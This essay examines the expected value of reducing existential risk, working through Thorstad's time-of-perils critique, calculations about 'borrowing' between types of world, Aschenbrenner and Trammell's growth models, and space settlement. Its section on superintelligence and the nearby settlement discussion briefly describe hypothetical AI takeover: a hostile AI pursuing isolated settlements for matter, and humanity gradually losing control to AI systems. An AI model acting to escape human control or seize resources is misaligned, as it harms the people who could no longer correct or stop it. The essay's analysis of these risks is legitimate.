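Vaupel and Yashin first assume that people who have been close to death later face the same death rates as anyone else their age. They then drop this assumption and give the people saved a separate life expectancy. They also divide the population into groups with different death rates and assign the people saved in each group that group's remaining life expectancy.

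Vaupel and Yashin's figures for American men and women in 1980 let us roughly check how much such differences matter. If we treat the whole population as one group, saving everyone's life once would increase life expectancy by 17.9%. If we treat men and women separately, the increase is 17.3%, with men contributing 9.6 points and women 7.7. Vaupel and Yashin don't discuss the gap, but we should expect the first figure to be higher. Men die younger, so at most ages more than half of the lives saved are men's, and if we use a single table for both sexes, we credit those men with some of the extra years that women live.

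The correction is only about 3% because men's and women's death rates aren't very different. In the two-worlds example, by contrast, one risk is two thousand times the other.

Unlike the action in the example, the demographers' second chance works whenever death comes. Suppose we could build a safeguard with a 10% chance of stopping humanity's first would-be catastrophe, however far off. Any world with a constant risk will almost certainly have a catastrophe eventually, so the safeguard would rescue a tenth of the safe worlds as well as a tenth of the dangerous ones. It would be worth about 100*v*, a thousand times as much as removing a tenth of this century's risk. However, in the safe world, 10,000 centuries would pass on average before anyone needed it, and it is hard to think of anything built today that would still work then.

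### What if the safe world's future grows?

Everything so far assumes that later centuries are worth no more than this one. If their value grows, the safe world matters much more.

Under linear growth, a relative reduction in risk is worth *fv*/*r* in each world, so the dangerous world contributes 0.45*v* to the value of the action and the safe world contributes 100*v*. The total is about a thousand times what it was without growth, and more than 99% of it comes from the safe world, where only one in 18,000 rescues happens.

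The simple product rises even faster, to about 220,000*v*, about 2,200 times too high. With quadratic growth, the action is worth about two million *v*, and the simple product is again about 2,200 times too high. The error can't get much worse than this, however fast value grows, because once nearly all the value is in the safe world, the error is the ratio between that world's share of the survivors and its share of the rescues.

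Someone could therefore accept the whole argument about rescued worlds, believe that the danger is probably permanent, and still think that reducing risk has enormous value. They would only need some credence in a very safe world whose future keeps getting better. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion with his model of space settlement. Once he allows for uncertainty about the inputs, a very small credence in favourable values is enough for work on survival to do more good than the alternative. This is right if the work raises the chance of survival as much in the favourable cases as in the others. If it raises that chance less where there is less danger, the credence has to be larger.

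With growth, the action's value depends almost entirely on what it does in the safe world, where the example assumes that it lowers the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. That figure is very uncertain. The safe world might be safe because engineered pandemics are impossible there, so that its remaining risk comes from asteroids and volcanoes. Work on pandemics would then achieve nothing in that world, and with linear growth its value would fall from 100*v* to 0.45*v*. If the action instead removed all of the safe world's risk this century, it would be worth about 1,000*v*. It is hard to estimate how much a programme reduces a risk of 20%, and much harder to tell whether it would reduce a risk of one in ten thousand at all.

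## How much of the value does a time of perils restore?

The time of perils hypothesis holds that today's danger will pass. Its name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets suddenly acquiring the power to destroy themselves. Some set limits soon enough to survive, and others perish. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad adds this hypothesis to Ord's model. The risk is *r* in each of *N* perilous centuries, beginning with this one, then falls to a much lower level and stays there.

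### What is it worth to get through a dangerous period?

Suppose again that an action removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they were. *D* is still *fr*, but *W* now has two parts. A rescued world gets this century for certain, the next with probability 1 − *r*, and so on until the perilous period ends. Those centuries are worth

*v*[1 + (1 − *r*) + … + (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹] = *v*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ]/*r*.

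The rescued world also has a chance of reaching safety. To get there, it must survive the other *N* − 1 perilous centuries, which has a probability of (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹. Let *S* be the expected value of the safe future for a world that gets that far. Multiplying both parts by *fr* gives the value of the action:

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *S*.

The first term covers the perilous centuries and is always less than *fv*, the value of the same action when the danger is permanent. Any large value must therefore come from the second term, which Thorstad calls the crucial factor. That term is the chance that the action prevents a catastrophe this century, times the chance that the rescued world survives the rest of the perilous period, times the value of the safe future.

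For example, suppose the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, which makes *S* 999*v*. If the action removes a tenth of this century's risk, the first term is 0.036*v* and the second is 0.02 × 0.8 × 999*v*, or almost 16*v*. The action is worth about 160 times as much as it would be if the danger were permanent. Thorstad gives the results for other cases:

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
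|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

(The text of Thorstad's draft gives 160 centuries for the example above, but his table and formula both give 16.)

If the danger ended with this century, the three rows would begin at 2*v*, 20*v* and 200*v*. Each further perilous century reduces the crucial factor by 20%, so it falls by about half every three centuries and by about 90% every ten.

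Thorstad illustrates the importance of *N* with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day until a danger passes, and can expect a long and happy life after that. If the danger lasts for a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving and should spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts for a year, the chance is less than one in 10³⁵, and Thorstad thinks the person would do better to make the remaining days as happy as possible.

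He also thinks that, as the perilous period approaches fifty centuries, it becomes very hard to see how any further change to the model could make the action very valuable. This is too strong, because a sufficiently valuable safe future could make up for a rescued world's roughly one in 56,000 chance of surviving the other 49 perilous centuries. If the later risk were one in ten million per century, a world that reached safety could expect Bostrom's billion years, and the action would be worth 3.7*v* with fifty perilous centuries and about 27,000*v* with ten. If each safe century were also worth a billion times as much as this one, the action would be worth billions of *v* in either case.

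Thorstad concludes that pessimism about risk generally weakens the case for reducing it, but the opposite can be true in a short time of perils. Suppose there are two perilous centuries, each with risk *r*, and the risk afterwards is 0.1% per century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 2*v* if *r* is 2%, 16*v* if it is 20% and 25*v* if it is 50%. A higher risk means more worlds to rescue, and each has only one more dangerous century to survive. With ten perilous centuries, the value is 1.7*v* at a risk of 2%, rises to 3.9*v* at 10%, and falls to 0.2*v* at 50%. With *N* perilous centuries, the crucial factor is highest when *r* is 1/*N*, so pessimism strengthens the case until the expected number of catastrophes during the perilous period is about one.

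If we don't know how long the period will last, we should average the action's value across the possible lengths, not calculate its value at the average length. Suppose we think one, ten and fifty centuries are equally likely, and the later risk is 0.01%. Averaging the values gives 76*v*, nearly all of it from the case in which the danger ends with this century. Using the average length, about twenty centuries, gives only 3*v*.

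The risk also doesn't need to fall all at once. If it halves every century, from 20% now to 10%, 5% and so on down to about 0.01%, a rescued world has an 81% chance of surviving until the risk is that low. The action is then worth 163*v*, about the same as if the danger ended suddenly after two centuries.

It matters much more whether the risk stays low. Thorstad pointed out in the forum discussion of his argument that the danger might return occasionally. Suppose it ends with this century, but each later century has a 1% chance of being as dangerous as this one. The average risk per later century is then 0.21% instead of 0.01%. A rescued world lasts about 480 centuries on average instead of 10,000, and the action is worth 9.5*v* instead of 200*v*.

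### Which worlds have both the danger and the future?

So far we have assumed that we live in a time of perils. In practice we have to divide our credence among three types of world. A permanently vulnerable world is dangerous now and always will be. A temporarily vulnerable world is dangerous now but will become safe if it survives. An invulnerable world is safe throughout.

The forum comment about "borrowing" refers to these three types of world. Only temporarily vulnerable worlds have both a serious danger to reduce now and a long future to gain. But an estimate that takes the danger from one of the other types and the long future from the other can be large even if we are certain that no temporarily vulnerable world exists.

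To see how large, suppose that the risk this century is 20% in both types of vulnerable world, and that the danger ends after this century in the temporary type. The risk in a safe century is 0.01%, whether the world has just become safe or always was. The action removes a tenth of this century's risk everywhere. We are 30% confident that our world is invulnerable, and we divide the other 70% between the two vulnerable types:

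| Credence in temporarily vulnerable worlds | Expected centuries, surviving worlds | Expected centuries, rescued worlds | Simple product | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,421 | 1,435 | 61.9*v* | 20.1*v* |
| 1% | 3,584 | 150 | 50.2*v* | 2.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 3,501 | 21 | 49.0*v* | 0.30*v* |
| 0% | 3,491 | 7 | 48.9*v* | 0.10*v* |

In the first row, the simple product is about three times too high because it assigns every rescue 4,421 centuries, the average future of the surviving worlds. That figure is too low for the one rescue in seven that happens in a temporarily vulnerable world, where the expected future is 10,000 centuries. But nearly all the other rescues happen in permanently vulnerable worlds, where the expected future is five centuries. The simple product includes about 53*v* from those worlds, where the action is worth only 0.06*v*.

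In the last row, the simple product is almost 500 times too high, and all of the excess comes from borrowing. From the first row to the last, the true gain falls by a factor of 200, but the simple product falls by only a fifth. Almost all of the action's value therefore depends on whether today's danger can pass, but someone who relied on the simple product would think this hardly matters.

Uncertainty about whether the danger will pass doesn't cause the error unless we are also unsure how dangerous this century is. Suppose we move the 30% credence from invulnerable worlds to permanently vulnerable ones and keep 10% in the temporary type. The present risk is then 20% in every world, so *D* doesn't vary, and the simple product and the true gain are both 20.1*v*. A pessimist who treats the 20% as settled can therefore use the simple product, as long as they include the worlds that never become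 safe when averaging the value of the future.

Two assumptions in the example raise the action's value. The first is that the perilous period lasts one century. If it lasts ten, a 10% credence in temporarily vulnerable worlds makes the action worth 2.8*v* instead of 20.1*v*, while the simple product only falls to 50.6*v*. The second is that the two vulnerable types are equally dangerous now. A world that will soon be safe may already be handling its dangers better than one that never will be. If its risk this century were 5% instead of 20%, the true gain in the first row would be 5.1*v*, because the action would rescue only a quarter as many of the worlds where rescues matter most.

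### Must we be nearly certain that safety will never come?

Shulman argued that pessimism about the length of the future requires being more than 99% sure that humanity will never become safe. Applied to Thorstad's argument, this reasoning would suggest that even a modest chance of becoming safe restores most of the value of reducing risk. Whether it does depends on which worlds have that chance.

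Suppose Anna and Ben are both 70% confident that our world is permanently vulnerable. Anna assigns the remaining 30% to a world that has been safe all along, and Ben assigns it to one that is dangerous now but will be safe from next century. The figures for each type of world are the same as before. If humanity survives this century, Anna expects it to last about 3,500 centuries and Ben about 3,000. Yet the action is worth 0.1*v* to Anna and 60*v* to Ben.

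Anna can accept Shulman's premise that humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a state of very low risk *if it survives the next few centuries*. On her view, 57% of the worlds that survive the next five centuries are invulnerable, because most of the vulnerable ones have perished by then. She is far from 99% sure that we will never be safe, and she has good reason to expect a long future. Still, she should value the action no more highly than someone who is certain that the danger is permanent.

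The reply therefore fails if our credence in a safe future is really credence that we were never in much danger, but succeeds if even a modest part of it is in worlds that are dangerous now and safe later. Shulman's own reasons for optimism mostly support Ben's view, because they describe how a dangerous world could become safe.

How much credence is enough depends on what follows the danger. This table shows the credence in temporarily vulnerable worlds that would double the action's value from 0.1*v*, if the present risk there is 20%:

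| Later risk per century | Danger ends after this century | After ten centuries | After fifty centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 27 | impossible |
| 0.01% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 270 | impossible |
| 0.00001% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 36 |

If the time of perils would be short and the safe future after it very long, rejecting the reply requires near-certainty that the danger is permanent. But if the danger would last fifty centuries, even certainty that it will end may add almost nothing to the value of reducing existential risk.

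Doubling 0.1*v* doesn't make it astronomical. With a later risk of 0.01% and no growth in value, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth at most 200*v*, even for someone certain that the danger is about to end. The action can have astronomical value only if the later risk is even lower or centuries become more valuable.

A practical decision may need much less. In a world with a permanent risk of 20%, the average of Thorstad's revised costs for biosecurity was about twelve times his global health benchmark. Biosecurity would match the benchmark if rescued worlds could expect about 60 centuries instead of 5. For someone sure that this century is dangerous, a credence of about 0.55% that the danger will end with it and leave a future of 10,000 centuries is enough. If the danger would instead last ten centuries, the necessary credence is about 4%. (Both figures assume that pandemics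 are equally likely in the two types of vulnerable world.)

### Small chances of a vast future

Even a small credence in a long, safe future can dominate the calculation, and the credence needed shrinks as that future gets longer. The philosopher Richard Chappell defends this kind of reasoning in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), arguing that a 1% chance that the stakes are extremely high is enough to make them high on average. He draws on work by Ord and colleagues, who pointed out that when a model gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the model is wrong may be far larger.

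Chappell was criticizing Thorstad, who had written in an earlier version of his argument that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false" and concluded that pessimism may count against the importance of reducing risk. Chappell objected that this conclusion requires the hypothesis to be so improbable that we could neglect it, not just unlikely. This is right, and Thorstad doesn't deny it. In the forum discussion of his argument, Thorstad had already agreed that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would make reducing risk astronomically valuable on many assumptions. He later explained that he had let readers choose their own probabilities because his arguments didn't support any particular number.

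Chappell's rule still needs care, because an action can be worth little even if the future may be worth a lot. Suppose we are 99% confident that our world is permanently vulnerable. If we give the remaining 1% to invulnerable worlds, the surviving worlds have an average of 130 centuries ahead of them instead of 5, but removing a tenth of this century's risk is still worth 0.1*v*. If we give the 1% to temporarily vulnerable worlds, the same action is worth 2.1*v*. A credible model with a vast future is relevant to the action only if the action has some effect in that model.

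This is easy to overlook, as in an argument by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog that Thorstad quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), an essay on what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if there is a 0.01% chance that the future will contain 10⁵² happy people, the expected number is at least 10⁴⁸. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 10²⁰ would then add 10²⁸ expected lives.

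This simple product is correct only if the action lowers the risk by one in 10²⁰ in the worlds where the 10⁵² people would live. If those worlds were mostly safe already, the effect there might be much smaller. But even if it were a million times smaller, the action would still add 10²² lives. When the imagined future is this large, correcting for borrowing can shrink the estimate by many orders of magnitude without changing the conclusion, unless the action does practically nothing in those worlds. The argument then depends on whether we should trust such small probabilities.

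Thorstad objects that anyone can make up improbable hypotheses with enormous stakes. His example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and he thinks supporters of the time of perils hypothesis need to argue that its probability is much higher, not just assume it. Chappell replied that the time of carols is far less credible, and that his original argument made an exception for cases where equally serious possibilities cancel out.

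The chance of a vast bad future could cancel much of the expected value of a vast good one. Suppose we have a 1% credence that a rescue leads to 10,000 good centuries, and a 0.9% credence that it leads to 10,000 equally bad ones. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 0.3*v* instead of 2.1*v*. A small credence in a vast good future therefore adds much value only if it is clearly larger than our credence in a vast bad one.

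Thorstad's other objection is that longtermists use the same reply too often. They may answer doubts about the time of perils by saying that it has at least a small probability, and then answer doubts about population size, ethics or decision theory the same way. Each reply divides the expected value by some factor. Thorstad calls this strategy "shedding zeroes", and he hopes that several objections together can defeat a conclusion that none could defeat alone.

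Casting doubt on the safe future works better when that future would be less valuable. If the danger ends after this century and the later risk is 0.01%, certainty about the time of perils makes the action worth 2,000 times as much as in a permanently vulnerable world. Dividing our credence in the safe future by 2,000 removes nearly all of that advantage. If the safe future lasts a billion years, we would have to divide our credence by a further factor of 1,000. If it contains 10⁵² people, we would have to lower it by dozens more orders of magnitude. Doubt about the safe future also can't by itself take the action's value below 0.1*v*, because the action is worth that much even if the danger is permanent.

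Some people would refuse to multiply tiny probabilities by vast values. *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a potion that almost certainly kills whoever drinks it but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving them, their family and their friends a happy life of a trillion years. On average, each of them gains a thousand years, so someone who maximises expected value should drink it. Most people find this crazy. But refusing such bets has an odd consequence too, because what we ought to do here could then depend on events on distant planets that nobody can affect.

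One compromise is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad mentions proposals of about 10⁻⁵ by the Marquis de Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ by the mathematician Émile Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ by the philosopher Bradley Monton. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible threshold would defeat longtermism, at least for society as a whole. People sensibly wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive, although the risk of dying is only about one in a million. Thorstad answers that the chance of success can fall below even Monton's threshold once we multiply together the probabilities that reflect our doubts about future risk, ethics and decision theory.

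One problem with a threshold is that the answer depends on how we group people's efforts. Grilo once estimated that a dollar lowers the near-term chance of extinction by about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Someone with a 0.1% credence that the danger is temporary would then give that dollar about a 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ chance of securing a long future, which is below Monton's threshold. If the effect grows in proportion to the spending, a billion dollars would have about a 2 × 10⁻⁷ chance, far above the threshold. It would be strange to ignore each dollar on its own but approve of the programme they pay for together.

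None of this matters much if the time of perils is reasonably likely. Suppose we are 10% confident that our world is dangerous now and will be safe from next century. An effort that cuts a 20% risk by a tenth then has a one-in-500 chance of saving a world with a long future, well above all three thresholds. If our credence is instead one in two million, the chance is one in a hundred million, and the case for the effort depends on how we should treat tiny probabilities.

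## How likely is it that today's danger is temporary?

Someone can expect humanity to have a long future without believing that today's danger will pass, as Anna did in the earlier example. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that we should assign a real chance to humanity reaching a state in which extinction is very unlikely. That seems right, but this chance makes a rescue more valuable only if some of the worlds that reach this state are dangerous now.

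The risk in those worlds must also fall a long way, and soon. If it falls from 20% a century only to 1%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth at most 2*v*, compared with 200*v* if it falls to 0.01%.

Whether the risk can fall so far depends on its causes. State risk comes from an ongoing situation and ends only if people remove the cause or learn to control it. For example, there is some chance of nuclear war every year while several countries have nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from a change, such as switching on a new kind of machine, and ends once the change is complete, unless another risky change follows.

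In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that pessimists blame technology for the present danger, and that future technology will be far more powerful. Their reasoning therefore seems to imply that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain how people will learn to manage what they invent.

### Growing wiser

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom, and Ord agrees. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. These would be virtues of civilisation as a whole, so humanity could become more patient even if the average person did not. Bostrom mentions the more modest hope of "an optimist" that prejudice will recede this century and people will get used to thinking about global risks.

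Thorstad objects that none of this explains why wisdom should grow quickly or how it would make the risk thousands of times smaller. He considers two of Ord's virtues, unity and patience. A united humanity would count the full benefit of preventing a global catastrophe, while a government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of it. But many countries have at least 5% of the world's people, he says, so unity could make safety at most twenty times as important to those in charge. (Only China and India are that large, though the United States is close.) To represent future generations, some countries have set up citizens' assemblies or appointed commissioners. Thorstad doubts that such reforms can go far, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

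Thorstad underestimates how much unity could reduce risk by counting only how much more a united humanity would care about safety. Rivalry between countries is itself a cause of danger. A world government would have nobody to fight a nuclear war against and less reason to rush a dangerous technology. Thorstad is more convincing when asking for a mechanism and a timetable. Countries have been trying to unite for a long time, and if wisdom took fifty centuries to arrive, it would come too late for almost every world facing a 20% risk per century.

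### Buying safety

The most developed argument that today's danger is temporary comes from economics. Leopold Aschenbrenner set it out in the 2020 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which models a society that divides its workers and researchers between producing things to consume and producing safety. Consumption raises the risk of catastrophe and safety lowers it. As people get richer, they gain less from an extra dollar of consumption and have more to lose by dying, so a sensible society shifts its effort towards safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety".

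The risk then rises before it falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some think pollution follows one, because countries tend to clean up once they can afford to. The fall isn't guaranteed in Aschenbrenner's model. If consumption increases the risk much faster than safety work reduces it, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but has two main doubts. The first is that consumption causes little of the risk that worries pessimists. Engineered pandemics and dangerous AI come from advances in technology. These advances also drive the safety sector, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids could steer one towards Earth, which Ord thinks is a reason not to develop it yet. Thorstad also doubts the model's assumption that society spends the best amount on safety.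 Safety benefits everyone, so each country would rather leave the cost to the others, and politicians seeking election have little reason to think about distant centuries.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) has the same title as an earlier paper but uses a rebuilt model. Technology determines how much people *could* consume, *A*. They consume a fraction *x* of this and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for measures such as early pandemic detection or by banning risky ways of producing goods. In the simulation, the yearly risk is proportional to *A* × *x*². If technology doubles and policy stays the same, the risk doubles. If people respond by halving *x*, they consume as much as before and the risk falls to half its original level.

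A planner chooses *x* to maximise welfare, and may care much less about future people than about present ones. Early on, when people are poor, the planner does best to sacrifice no consumption and let the risk grow. Later, the planner cuts consumption until the welfare lost by giving up another 1% equals the benefit of the lower risk. That benefit is proportional to the current risk multiplied by the value of civilisation's future. If extra consumption does little for rich people, the value of the future eventually levels off, and the risk then falls in proportion to the welfare cost of giving up another 1%.

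Whether the danger is temporary therefore depends on how quickly extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer. In the simulation, someone ten times as rich loses only about a third as much welfare from a 1% cut in consumption, so the yearly risk falls by about two-thirds each time consumption grows tenfold. The total risk over all time is then finite, and humanity has a chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe. If a 1% cut reduces rich people's welfare at least as much as poor people's, the risk falls too slowly or not at all, and a catastrophe is eventually certain. The paper cites several economic studies as evidence that the welfare loss shrinks as people get richer.

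The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today, peaks around the middle of this century and then declines, eventually by 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from now on. The risk over the next hundred years is roughly 13%, so a world that survives them has about a three-in-four chance of lasting safety. This time of perils lasts many centuries, but a rescued world will probably outlive it because the risk in each century is moderate and keeps shrinking.

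These figures show what is possible and are not a forecast. Today's risk was chosen to match the Stern Review, and some of the other numbers were chosen to make the rise and fall easy to see on a graph.

They believe the new model answers Thorstad's criticism. It does answer his first doubt, because technology drives the risk in the new model. But they also assume that whenever technology advances, people can reduce the risk by holding consumption steady and spending the entire gain on safety. They write that if this were false, a catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. Thorstad's example of asteroid deflection is a reason to wonder whether more spending can always reduce the risk.

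His doubt about optimal policy remains, and the simulation can show how serious it is. Suppose the planner counted only a twentieth of the benefit of safety, as a country with 5% of the world's people might. The sacrifices would begin about 110 years later, when the yearly risk had reached 1.6%. The danger would still be temporary, but humanity's chance of surviving it would be roughly 2% instead of 65%.

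Rivalry between countries could be worse than neglect. In a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online post about Aschenbrenner's original research, Shulman argued that countries buy dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however much they already consume. If so, they won't stop just because they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse their results. They cite Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from optimal even for people who care little about the distant future.

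People may also notice the danger too late, as Growiec and Prettner argue about AI in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). If the values of very powerful AI systems become fixed before anyone realises the systems are dangerous, society may never take the precautions that Aschenbrenner's model predicts. In their April 2026 revision, they conclude that current work on AI safety is insufficient for the scale and urgency of the risk. Another obstacle, described in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), is that people who expect to go extinct have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner already takes this into account, and the risk still falls, so the effect delays the shift to safety but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

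The main change in the latest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (December 2025), is that they now look for the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk. They find that this rate is typically positive and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on a business blog, quotes their explanation of the case where developing technology is also risky. Going faster can then add risk, which may limit the safest speed, but that speed is above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

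People could make the world permanently vulnerable by freezing technology at a dangerous level. If the risk at that level was 20% a century, it would stay at 20%. But if all the danger comes from making discoveries, a society that stopped doing research would be safe at once. A model by the economist Charles Jones, which compares research to Russian roulette, makes this assumption and finds that a sufficiently rich society does stop.

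### Settlements that cut themselves off

Thorstad argues that settling other planets would protect us mainly against natural disasters, which are a tiny part of the total risk. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, accepts that many settlements would remain vulnerable to man-made dangers, but doubts that all would. Distance would make attacks slow and mostly pointless, as it once did between Europe and the Americas. A hostile AI or a dangerous ideology could still spread by radio at the speed of light, but only to settlements that were listening. Some people would leave Earth to get away from everyone else, for religious or moral reasons or to protect humanity from extinction, and they would work hard to block contact. Only a minority of settlements would need to succeed for humanity to have a long future.

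The commenter titotal replied that an AI able to destroy humanity on Earth wouldn't need anyone to listen, because it could send a probe, and even today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits at the edge of the solar system. But as titotal pointed out, the same is true of isolated islanders on Earth, and an AI that wanted all available matter for its computers would have a reason to take both. Another commenter, Kai Williams, noted that people on other planets would need advanced technology just to stay alive, and might depend on Earth for it. That need for technology also makes it hard to believe Rendall's suggestion that some settlements might survive by returning to a Stone Age life.

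Settling space could even increase the risk. JordanStone imagined technologies that a single settlement could use to destroy all the others, such as self-replicating robots or a physics experiment that triggers the collapse of space. The more settlements there were, the more likely it would be that somebody built one. Rendall answered that most scholars who compare attack and defence in wars on Earth think defence usually has the advantage, and that great distances should increase that advantage. This would help settlements resist robots, but it wouldn't protect them from the collapse of space.

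The protection from settling other planets depends on how much of the risk all the settlements share. Ten settlements with independent risks would almost never all perish in the same century. But if there is also a 1% chance per century of something that destroys them all, humanity can't expect to last more than a hundred centuries, however many planets it settles. Rendall gives good reasons to think that the shared risk is smaller than the total risk, but less reason to think that it is as small as 0.01%, or that hermit settlements will exist within the few centuries that a dangerous world is likely to last.

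### After superintelligence

Many people think the strongest argument that today's danger is temporary is that AI might end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote but says the question is too difficult to address in one paper. In the 2022 forum discussion, a commenter objected to any suggestion that *only* AI could bring safety, because people organised in new ways might also build institutions that reliably correct their own errors. The commenter thought such institutions were currently far out of reach, though, and that AI was by some way the best argument.

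There are two arguments that today's danger is temporary. One is that humanity faces the danger from AI only once. Somebody will eventually build a system more capable than people, and if it doesn't destroy us, any later hostile system will have to defeat an opponent that is at least as capable and had a head start. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall similarly describes superintelligence as a transition rather than a risk we run every year.

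The other argument is that AI would protect us from every other threat. Shulman expects AI systems to enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, and defences to become good enough to make such weapons much less useful. Rendall thinks a single benevolent superintelligence with a permanent lead over any competitor might neutralise all other threats.

Most of the value depends on the second argument. In the earlier example, pandemics contribute 3 points to a total risk of 20%. If the other 17 come from AI and never return, a rescued world can expect to last about 33 centuries, and removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 0.7*v*. That is seven times what it would be worth if all the danger were permanent, but far below the 200*v* it would be worth if AI also reduced later risk to 0.01%.

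There are reasons to doubt that the danger from AI would end so neatly. Aschenbrenner himself, according to the newsletter article *AI acceleration* (2025), thinks the main threat from superintelligence is that it will give many people cheap access to new means of mass destruction. This danger is a state risk, since it lasts as long as the knowledge does. Growiec and Prettner describe another slow danger, in which humanity gradually loses control of its affairs to AI systems without a decisive defeat. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asks how people can "forever" keep power over entities more powerful than themselves. If each new generation of AI poses that problem again, surviving the first will not end the danger.

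There may also be hurdles that no one has listed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns against treating a threat as improbable because it is hard to imagine. People once had no idea what a virus was, yet biological warfare became a real danger. The warning is aimed at people who dismiss superintelligence, but it applies equally to those who assume that nothing worse will come after it.

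A system able to stop anyone, anywhere, from building a dangerous weapon could itself be a catastrophe, because it could probably also stop people from doing anything else its controllers disliked. *AI acceleration* refers to Ord's idea of a "world in chains", where a worldwide tyranny uses surveillance to make resistance impossible. Such a world might last for a billion years, but it would still count as an existential catastrophe.

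Rendall suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why he hadn't chosen 0.5% or 50%, he said it was a subjective judgement, that 0.5% seemed too low, and that the right number might be above 10%. Even 5% is more than the credence biosecurity needed in the earlier example to match the best global health charities. But part of Rendall's optimism rests on the possibility that superintelligence can't be built. In that case AI was never a danger, and work on AI safety would have nothing to prevent. So only part of his 5% or 10% is credence that today's danger is temporary.

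### What the past can rule out

Some people in the 2022 discussion tried to settle the question without a theory of AI or economics, by asking which pattern of risk is most plausible to begin with. One commenter assumed that the risk is high this century and compared three possibilities: it has always been high, it rose recently and will stay high, or it rose recently and will soon fall again.

The past is strong evidence against the first. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, and at a risk of 20% a century its chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in 10²⁹⁰. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk from nature is below one in 870,000 a year, based on records of large natural disasters and on how long other species of mammal last. That limit is about 0.01% a century, the figure used above for a safe world. The evidence from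 other mammals is useful because people can only observe a past that they survived, which makes our own record slightly less reliable as evidence of low risk.

The commenter then argued that a temporary peak in risk is no more surprising than a permanent step up, so we would need a strong argument for the step to put the probability of a peak below 10%, let alone at one in 100,000. The commenter compared this with risks to individual people. An infection raises the chance of death only for a while, and someone who escapes a gunman is soon as safe as before. Almost nobody faces a one-in-four chance of death for many periods in a row.

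The commenter acknowledged that these comparisons also give a reason for caution. People who recover from an illness may return to their normal level of risk, but they hardly ever drop far below it. By analogy, humanity might return to the natural level of 0.01% a century, but the comparison doesn't support expecting a future so safe that it lasts a billion years.

Another participant replied that the list was too short, because the risk might also oscillate, drift at random or keep rising. If it oscillates, the long period of low risk behind us suggests that each swing is very slow, so the present high could last a very long time. If it changes only in rare, sudden jumps, we have just seen one and shouldn't expect another soon. It also isn't enough for the risk to fall eventually, because Thorstad was asking about a *short* peak followed by *very low* risk. The first commenter called omitting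 oscillation "a pretty large mistake" and accepted that such considerations alone might justify being 90% or even 99.9% sure that there is no such peak, but not much surer.

Oscillating risk matters because even occasional returns of the danger greatly lower the value of reducing risk today. If the risk is 20% in one century out of every ten and 0.01% in the rest, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth only about one *v*.

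Both sides also largely agreed that forecasting from priors alone has limits. The recent rise in risk came from technology, so a forecast that ignores technology leaves out the main cause. The historical record rules out a risk that was always high, but it fits a permanent rise and a temporary peak equally well. To choose between them, we have to judge whether people will become able and willing to control what they invent. The priors allow a probability of about 0.1% to 10% that today's danger is temporary, and the case for a higher probability depends mostly on whether advanced AI can provide lasting protection.

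### Evidence from a rescue

Bayes' rule supports MacAskill and Trammell's claim that a world saved from catastrophe was probably a high-risk one. But the rescue is a sign of permanent danger only if we also assume that the risk stays high, and whether it does so over centuries is in dispute.

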